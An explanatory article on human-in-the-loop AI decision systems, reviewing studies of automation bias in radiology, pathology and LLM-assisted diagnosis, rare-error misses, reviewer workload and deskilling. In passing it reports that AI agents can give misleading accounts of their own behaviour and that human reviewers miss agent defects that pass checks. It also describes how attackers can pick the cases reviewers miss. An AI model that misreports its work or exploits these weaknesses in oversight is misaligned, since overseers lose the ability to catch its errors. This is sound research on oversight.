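# Human-in-the-loop decision systems and the security risks of relying on AI recommendations

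## What is a human-in-the-loop decision system, and what is the person there to do?

In a human-in-the-loop decision system, an AI system produces a recommendation and a person must review it, or make the decision, before anything takes effect. The recommendation can be a label, a score, a ranking, an alert, a summary or a proposed action. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, public agencies use them to score risk, and armed forces use them to propose targets. In most of these settings the person is also the declared safeguard, expected to notice when the software is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model.

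### From the scan to the outcome

For example, a radiologist may use software to help read a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The image is the input. The software analyses it and recommends a category from BI-RADS (the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), which radiologists use to classify their findings. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explains that the category is not a diagnosis but helps doctors choose the next step in care. One simulation study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, groups categories 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as a grey zone, and 4 and 5 as malignant, so a shift of one category can change what happens to the patient. The screen may also show an explanation in the form of a heat map, a coloured overlay on the image that the radiologist can switch off. She then makes the human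 decision by entering a category of her own. The outcome is what follows, such as a routine appointment, more imaging or a biopsy, and in time finding out whether the patient had cancer.

An error can enter at any point in this chain, but the radiologist sees only the image, the category and the heat map. She does not see how the software got from the image to the category, how often it fails on patients like this one, or whether anyone changed the image or the software before it reached her.

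The screen described here comes from an experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested category for each. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was a simulation, which the radiologists believed was real. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the following 40 were wrong. The radiologists could see the mammogram throughout and enter any category they liked, yet even the most experienced were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

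Other people may oversee the system along with the person who reads the scan. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which software looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The clinician who reads the scan uses the tool, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy. The auditor and the safety officer may spot a pattern over weeks, but stopping a single wrong recommendation before it reaches the patient usually falls to the clinician reading the scan.

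### Four jobs for the person

The radiologist decides with advice. She can examine the case herself and compare her reading with the software's suggestion, and she would have to reach a decision even without the software. No other arrangement gives the person as much information to base a decision on. But once she has seen the suggested category, she can no longer find out what she would have concluded without it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people agreed more readily with an AI system's answer when they saw it before forming their own.

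An approver accepts or refuses an action that the system has already worked out. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal, ask their users for permission in this way as they run. Amazon has reportedly said that its junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The approver sees the proposed action and any explanation the system gives. The steps behind it (which tools the agent used, what it passed to them, where it changed its plan) are often too many and too fast to follow, and Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

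With a veto, the system acts unless somebody stops it, so inattention has the same effect as consent. Strictly, this is a borderline case of a human in the loop, because the system doesn't wait for the person's approval, and many writers call it "on the loop" instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists on-the-loop monitoring beside approval checkpoints and batch review, because people cannot approve every action once agents run long chains of them. The person may see a good deal about the system's state but has no sign of when they need to intervene. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

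The person's narrowest job is to review only the cases that the system has ranked or flagged. Suppose an official has ten thousand benefit claims and opens only the two hundred with the highest fraud scores. She may have the whole file for each of these and may judge it carefully, but she doesn't see the other 9,800. She can dismiss a false alarm, but however skilled she is, she can't catch a fraudulent claim that the software missed.

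You can't tell from a job title which of these roles a person has. A radiologist with a long queue who glances at the suggested category and clicks to accept it has become an approver. If the hospital's software also decides which scans she sees, she is partly a reviewer of flags. Anyone judging the safeguard has to look at how people ordinarily do the work.

Organisations want different things from the person. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* notes that full automation is often best for rigid tasks with little chance of failure. For tasks that do need a person, Gaube and colleagues separate three aims, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means spotting inadequate output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means that the person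 and system together do better than either alone, which requires the person to reject bad advice and accept good advice. Most claims about the human safeguard are about error detection. The person can also serve a purpose that few design documents would state, which is to absorb the legal and moral blame when the whole system malfunctions, even if they never catch an error. The Straits Times describes this role using Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone".

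### Where the vocabulary comes from

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described these problems in process plants and flight decks decades before present-day AI. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable, automate as much as possible, and leave the operator with whatever was too hard to automate, chiefly watching the computer and taking over when it fails. But plants install the computer because it does the job better and faster than a person can, and with more variables. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the original task, it is also a weak basis for judging the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called this monitoring job "an impossible task". She added that skills decay without use, so a once-expert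 operator may be a novice again in an emergency, when the work requires more skill than usual.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways the use of automation goes wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much. *Disuse* is neglecting it, which they blamed largely on false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who still have to work with it. Misuse and disuse correspond to what later writers on AI call over-reliance, or accepting advice that should be rejected, and under-reliance, or rejecting advice that should be accepted. Lee and See give an example of each. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring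 AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, calls under-reliance algorithmic aversion.

Over-reliance describes a result, whatever its cause. The person may be tired, hurried, or following a sensible rule (this tool is nearly always right) in a case where it fails. *Automation bias* is a more specific term for the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that this tendency persists with newer AI tools. It produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a radiologist enters the suggested category although the image contradicts it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on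 mammography* reports a study of omission errors. When the AI wrongly marked nothing, readers spent less time looking at the cancers, and their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%.

The early laboratory evidence for both errors came from a flight simulator. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and reported waypoints on a map. They had 100 events to respond to over eight trials. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The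 aid failed to announce six of the events, and on six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, of the 6 events where the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none to follow |
| Correct, of the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
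| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

All but one student in the aided group followed at least one of the six wrong instructions, and 23.1% followed all six. The students were undergraduates with ten minutes of full practice and nothing at stake, so these figures are a poor guide to what a working pilot would do. The comparison between the groups is still sound, because both faced the same events and the students without the aid got nearly all of the twelve awkward ones right.

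The aided students did better overall (bottom row of the table), because the aid helped on the 88 events where it worked and failed on only 12. On these averages, if the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped improving overall performance once it failed on about one event in five, though they might well have grown warier before then. So whether a person with a fallible aid does better than a person without one depends on how often the aid fails, and a good average can hide very poor performance when it does.

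The same experiment shows why trust and reliance need to be distinguished. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the advice. The students in the aided group underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. An operator may also trust a system but have no time to engage it. If an official says she is sceptical of a risk score, that is evidence about her trust, but finding out whether she checks the score requires observing how she uses it.

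### What a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

A person can catch a wrong recommendation only with evidence that does not come from the system that made it, such as the mammogram or the gauges in the simulator. A summary written by the agent that proposes the action doesn't qualify, because whatever misled the agent may also have shaped the summary. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only "if the human can independently see into the loop". Some designs make this impossible from the start. The official with the ranked claims, for example, has no evidence about the cases below the cut.

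The reviewer also needs the time and skill to use that evidence. Bainbridge noticed that operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over in seconds has no time to build that understanding. The reviewer must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong answer, but automation removes much of the daily practice that builds this skill.

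The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the system, which means being able to change the result without having to win an argument each time. Gaube and colleagues say that intervention depends on understanding enough to see that action is necessary and having the control to carry it out. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control. For example, a clerk who must write a page of justification to reject a score, but nothing to accept it, is formally allowed to overrule the system but discouraged from doing so.

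All three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The students in the simulator had accurate gauges and were free to ignore the aid. The radiologists had the image and years of training, and they made the final decision. Many of them still followed the wrong advice.

### Errors that happen and errors that someone selects

Most of these examples involve accidental errors, caused by things like a blurred image, a patient unlike those in the training data, or a navigation fault at sea. Such errors are a matter of safety. They occur wherever the system is weak, and a reviewer will easily see some of them. Security deals with errors that an attacker selects. The attacker can pick the case, the wording or the moment with the reviewer in mind, and discard the attempts that she would catch. Gaube and colleagues include spotting malicious manipulation among the overseer's duties, so the same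 person has to cope with both kinds of error. But her success rate against accidental errors is weak evidence of how she would do against selected ones, because the attacker can select the cases she tends to miss. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, describe an attack that fools only the model as halfway to success, since the wrong output still has to get past the reviewer and into the final decision.

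## How often do people follow advice that is wrong?

Medicine offers the most direct measurements, because experimenters can show doctors a recommendation known to be wrong and record what they enter. The published figures run from 7% to roughly 80%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted, so readers need to know what a figure is a percentage of before using it to judge a safeguard. The most useful measure would be the acceptance rate for wrong advice, which is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Most of the studies below measure something slightly different.

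### Wrong categories on mammograms

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the system's first ten suggested categories were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the last 40, 12 were wrong. The researchers compared three groups of radiologists, and the most senior group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
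| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about one time in five, and the very experienced did so a little under half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most influenced by suggested categories that were too high, with ratings that showed more than three times as much bias as those of the very experienced group (4.0 against 1.2 on the study's measure). Ratings that are too high tend to send healthy women for further tests.

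These figures give only an upper limit on how often the radiologists accepted wrong suggestions, because a radiologist who ignored the suggestion and picked a different wrong category also counts as wrong. The inexperienced group accepted at most about 80% of the wrong suggestions, and the very experienced group at most about 55%. The comparison is also between images with right suggestions and images with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Right suggestions presumably helped them. If the inexperienced group would have scored 65% unaided, for example, wrong suggestions lowered its accuracy by 45 percentage points, not 60.

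*Augmentation or erosion?* gives two more reasons not to apply the percentages to clinical practice. Systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient depended on the ratings in the experiment. The review considers the experiment good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but poor evidence of how much damage this does in routine screening. A smaller experiment on a different task did record how readers performed without AI.

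*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall, that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The numbers are small, but the same people read the same scans both times, so the false alarm is the most likely cause of the change. Long experience seems to have protected readers completely on this task, unlike in mammography.

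### Why the pathology figure is only 7%

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that bad advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in 7% of cases. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this result from the same experiment.

The 28 participants were pathology experts, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, the same 20 with an estimate from a working AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

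Pathologists make this estimate because some genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. The researchers therefore used the 25% threshold required for direct DNA sequencing, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts switched from their earlier answer to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all 560 estimates.

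But the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right and those where the expert had already been wrong alone, and neither kind could have produced the error the researchers were counting. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, which makes 140 estimates, and the experts had been right on 100 of those when working alone. The same 38 errors would then mean that the experts accepted the AI's wrong advice in 38% of the cases they had judged correctly alone.

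The mammography figures also shrink when errors caused by wrong advice are counted as a share of all ratings, as in the pathology study. This estimate assumes that each group of radiologists would have done as well unaided as with correct suggestions, which probably overstates the damage. On that assumption, wrong advice lowered the very experienced group's accuracy by 37 percentage points on 12 of the 40 images, making about 11% of all their ratings wrong. For the inexperienced group, the share was 18%. Both figures are much closer to the pathology study's 7% than to 80%.

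The tasks differ too. A radiologist can enter the AI's suggested category unchanged, while a pathologist working on a scale from 0 to 100 can move part of the way towards the AI's estimate. If the pathologist's own estimate is 40% and the AI's is 20%, she may settle on 30%. That shift doesn't count as an overturned answer, because 30% is still above the 25% cutoff.

Rosbach and colleagues measured these partial shifts separately, by modelling each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had almost as much weight (0.44) as the expert's own (0.55). Some of the AI's weight may not reflect its influence, since a second look at the slide could bring the expert closer to the truth and therefore closer to any accurate AI estimate. But experts moved toward the AI's estimate whether it would make their answer better or worse. Some of the 38 overturned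 answers may also not be due to the AI, because no group repeated the task without it to show how often experts change their minds anyway.

On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without a time limit, their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. But when experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

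### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give a diagnosis with reasons and suggested tests, so a doctor has more to check than with a single category or percentage. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional reference material, or both. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

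About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Reviewers who didn't know each doctor's group scored the answers with a rubric that the trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes as designed to detect uncritical acceptance of errors. Doctors with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 points. On the broader score for diagnostic reasoning, it was 14 points.

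The second group received wrong advice on only half of its cases, so these averages understate the effect of wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with correct advice, the gap on the other three was about 37 points, and it would be wider among the doctors who read the advice. But the comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, so some of the gap comes from help that the second group never received. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training helps. It does show that doctors with this much training still made many more mistakes when the advice was wrong.

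A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with 72 doctors trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1. It tested a warning display, which raised scores by 7.6 points. Both groups saw recommendations with planted errors, so the trial doesn't provide a second estimate of how much such errors lower scores.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) supplies the missing baseline, which is how often doctors arrive at the AI's wrong diagnosis without having seen it. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the rest,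 it ran without showing the doctor anything, which allowed the researchers to measure the baseline.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors agreed with it in 38.8% of consultations where it was hidden from them and 55.8% of those where they could see it. Most of the agreement in the second group would therefore probably have occurred without the display. The estimated effect of showing the suggestion was 17 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), and the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in the odds of agreement to a fivefold increase. The result is concerning enough to follow up in a larger trial. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

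The 38.8% also matters because the doctors and the model erred in the same direction on hard cases. Even a doctor who formed her own opinion first would often have confirmed the AI's mistake, so human review is useful mainly for catching errors the reviewer would not have made herself.

The assistant also helped somewhat in the same trial. Doctors who could see it included a correct diagnosis among their final answers (up to three) in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for doctors who had neither the assistant nor any reference material.

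### What doctors' notes can reveal

Experiments with planted errors tend to contain far more bad advice than a doctor would normally see. In a field trial, the patients are real and the errors are the system's own, but it is much harder to tell which recommendations were wrong.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,069 patients who saw 111 specialists at two medical centres in western China. About two thirds of the patients first talked to PreA, a chatbot that asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. For the rest, specialists received only the patient's age and sex. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on a PreA report before the patient came in. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own, compared with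 4.41 minutes without it.

Tao and colleagues worried that specialists might adopt what the chatbot wrote. If they did, the notes on PreA patients should differ from the notes on other patients, and a classifier (a program that sorts texts into groups) should be able to tell them apart. The classifier did little better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The notes also did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including diagnosis and treatment. The researchers call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

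The classifier result is reasonable evidence that specialists were not copying whole passages, which would probably have left a recognisable style, but we can learn very little from it about how often they accepted a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who reads "gastritis" in the report and writes it in her notes produces the same entry as a doctor who worked it out alone. Suppose the chatbot was wrong about one patient in 20 and the specialists accepted half of its errors. Among the 1,380 patients who used it, there would be about 35 wrong diagnoses across 24 medical disciplines, and a classifier that compares whole groups of notes would be unlikely to detect them.

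Other results from the trial suggest that the reports had some influence. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of the cases that the researchers compared. The two differed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the notes, and in the rest the specialist had left the entry blank. So when specialists wrote down a diagnosis, it nearly always matched the chatbot's. That could mean that the chatbot was usually right, or that the specialists deferred to it. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. If the diagnoses were useful for those decisions, they probably affected them.

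To measure over-reliance here, researchers would need the chatbot's diagnosis for patients whose specialist never saw it, as in the Spanish simulation, and an independent judgement of which diagnosis was right.

### Does the pair do better than either alone?

Whether a person and an AI work well together depends on how often the person follows right advice, as well as how often they follow wrong advice. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to a summary by the medical reference service Epocrates, collaboration improved results when the humans were better than the model and made them worse when the model was better. "Worse" here means worse than the better of the two working alone, so a doctor using a very good model can do worse than the model and still do better than she would have done unaided.

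The pattern makes sense because this kind of synergy depends on sorting good advice from bad. People who are better than the model at the task can usually do that, while people who are worse will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. This is a problem for using people as a safeguard, since organisations often bring in a model precisely because it outperforms their staff, as Bainbridge observed of process plants.

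*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues that fits this account. Fifty doctors, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference well within chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have relied on the model too little or asked it poor questions, but the trial tested neither explanation. The pathologists were also reluctant to change their minds, whether the AI was right or wrong. Doctors have difficulty telling which of the software's suggestions to follow, but they do not simply follow them all.

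Breast screening shows that a person and an AI can do well together even though people are bad at rejecting the AI's errors. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, with no sign of more cancers surfacing between screening rounds. This is compatible with the results of Dratsch and colleagues because, as with the aid in the flight simulator, the benefit can outweigh the harm from wrong suggestions that people accept, as long as those are rare.

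### Why people accept wrong advice

The effort of checking advice is probably an important reason people follow it when it is wrong. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify. A doctor can check a spot that software marks on a scan by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis proposed by a language model takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. Experience makes checking easier. Some of the false alarms in the aneurysm study were harmless variations in the shape of an artery, which a very experienced reader can presumably recognise quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* nevertheless classes this explanation as a hypothesis, because the trials it covers did not test it directly.

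A reader may also never start checking. In the ten-reader mammography study that AuntMinnie reported, readers spent less time looking at unmarked cancers. This fits the explanation, since an unmarked area gives the reader nothing to accept or reject.

Low confidence may lead people to rely more on AI, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for inexperience. Rosbach and colleagues scored experts' reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it fully). They sorted the experts into four bands of experience. Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up, so experts with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Reliance was only 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, and this result was on the border of statistical significance.

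The relationship was the opposite for confidence in the *aided* estimate, which was higher when experts had relied more on the AI. Either could be the cause, since agreeing with a computer may itself be reassuring. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* offers some support for the idea that agreement reassures people. When radiology residents changed only their confidence and not their rating, their main reason was that they trusted the AI over their first judgement. A reviewer's stated confidence in an answer after seeing the advice is therefore little evidence that she checked it.

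Anchoring is the influence of an initial piece of information on later judgements, even when that information is irrelevant. The weight of 0.44 that experts gave the AI's estimate in the pathology experiment is a measure of it. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that it is rational to give independent, well-intentioned advice about half the weight, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards it. The problem, however, is that the experts gave less weight to the AI's poorer estimates but could not disregard them.

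*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. At least part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary way people take advice when they are unsure.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Bad advice overturned the same number of right answers with the countdown as without it, 19 out of 280. But with the countdown, those wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it, and the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. With so few overturned answers, the study could easily have missed a change in their frequency. Some earlier experiments outside medicine found more reliance on automation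 under time pressure, while others found less. A countdown on a single image also differs from the pressure of a working day in pathology, which comes from the number of samples still waiting.

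## Does the person's check weaken with time and volume?

The experiments on wrong advice included many errors in a few dozen cases. A working reviewer may use the same system for years and see a serious error once a month. Her check can weaken because errors are so rare that she stops expecting them, because the queue leaves her too little time for each case, or because she gets worse at a task she no longer practises. These problems look the same from outside, because in each case she approves too many recommendations, but they need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers, for example, shortens the queue but doesn't make errors less rare or restore a lost skill.

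### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for targets miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in simulated airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets can be even rarer in real work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

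Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain the effect with signal detection theory, which separates a searcher's sensitivity (how well she can tell targets from everything else) from her criterion (how much evidence she wants before she reports a target). The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of targets she finds, F is the share of empty images in which she reports a target, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. When targets become rare, sensitivity changes little but the criterion rises. Suppose a searcher finds 93% of targets and raises a false alarm on 3% of empty images. If rarity makes her more reluctant to report targets, so that she finds only 70% of them, and her sensitivity stays the same, her false alarms fall to about 0.2%.

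Researchers have proposed other causes too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes answer "nothing there" out of habit and too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Training does not remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport security staff among those who show it. Of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that these bursts also raised false alarms.

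Feedback can also make the effect worse. People who learn after every trial whether they were right discover that "nothing there" is nearly always the correct answer. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying blast cells (immature blood cells) in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback. An official who approves benefit claims seldom hears whether a claim was sound, so rarity may affect her less than the baggage figures suggest.

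The people in these experiments were looking for an object in an image, while a reviewer has to decide whether a proposed answer is wrong. It is reasonable to expect the same effect in reviewers, but this is an inference. If it does occur, reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors made by a more accurate system. At the miss rates in the baggage figures, a system that is wrong half the time makes 500 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and the reviewer misses 35 of them. A system that is wrong 1% of the time makes 10 errors, and the reviewer misses three. The more accurate system is still safer when errors are accidental, because far fewer are missed in total, even though each one is about four times as likely to be missed.

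A study of AI-written code comes closer to the reviewer's task. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the defects that passed, while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence.

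The study did not deliberately vary how common errors were, so it does not show that rarity caused these misses. But in earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, the researchers heard that repeated success makes checking seem less worthwhile. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another had started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

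### Seconds per case

As an illustration, suppose a reviewer works seven hours a day and takes three minutes to check a case properly, by opening the file and comparing it with the recommendation. She can then check 140 cases a day.

| Cases per day | Seconds available per case | Share that could get a three-minute check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 180 | 100% |
| 500 | 50 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 14% |
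| 2,000 | 13 | 7% |

The last column assumes that she checks some cases fully and approves the rest unread. With 1,000 cases, she could instead spend 25 seconds on each, which is enough to read a short summary but not to examine the case file. Either way, the organisation can truthfully report that a person approved every case.

In the Chinese chatbot trial, specialists doing real work spent about 15 seconds on each report before the patient came in. That may have been enough, because they could then question the patient. An official with 15 seconds and nobody to question would be relying on the report alone.

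When each case is long, the number of cases understates the work of reviewing them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an AI agent can produce plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work from a detailed list of its steps missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An organisation that measured only review speed would have counted this as a success. Agents that ask for permission as they work also add each request to the reviewer's queue.

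AI can reduce the reviewer's workload. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the Swedish breast-screening trial, the scan-reading workload fell by 44% while the number of cancers found went up. Whether this strengthens the human check depends on whether the clinic uses the saved time to give radiologists longer on difficult scans or to give them more scans.

### Do doctors lose the skill?

In colonoscopy, a clinic can measure doctors' skill directly by switching off the AI and counting what they find. The doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

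*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

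The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). That is a drop of 6.0 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a drop of 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

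The main objection is that the study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so other changes that winter could explain the drop. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that this heavier workload may have lowered the detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. If he is right about the workload, the best-known evidence for loss of skill partly reflects the effect of volume.

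Another result from the study suggests the same thing. In the months after AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations that used it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, so if only unaided skill had suffered, the rate with AI should have been well above the earlier 28.4%. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI, perhaps workload, a different mix of patients, or doctors becoming less attentive in general. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that the trials may have overstated AI's benefit because exposure to AI had already weakened the unaided skills of doctors in the comparison groups.

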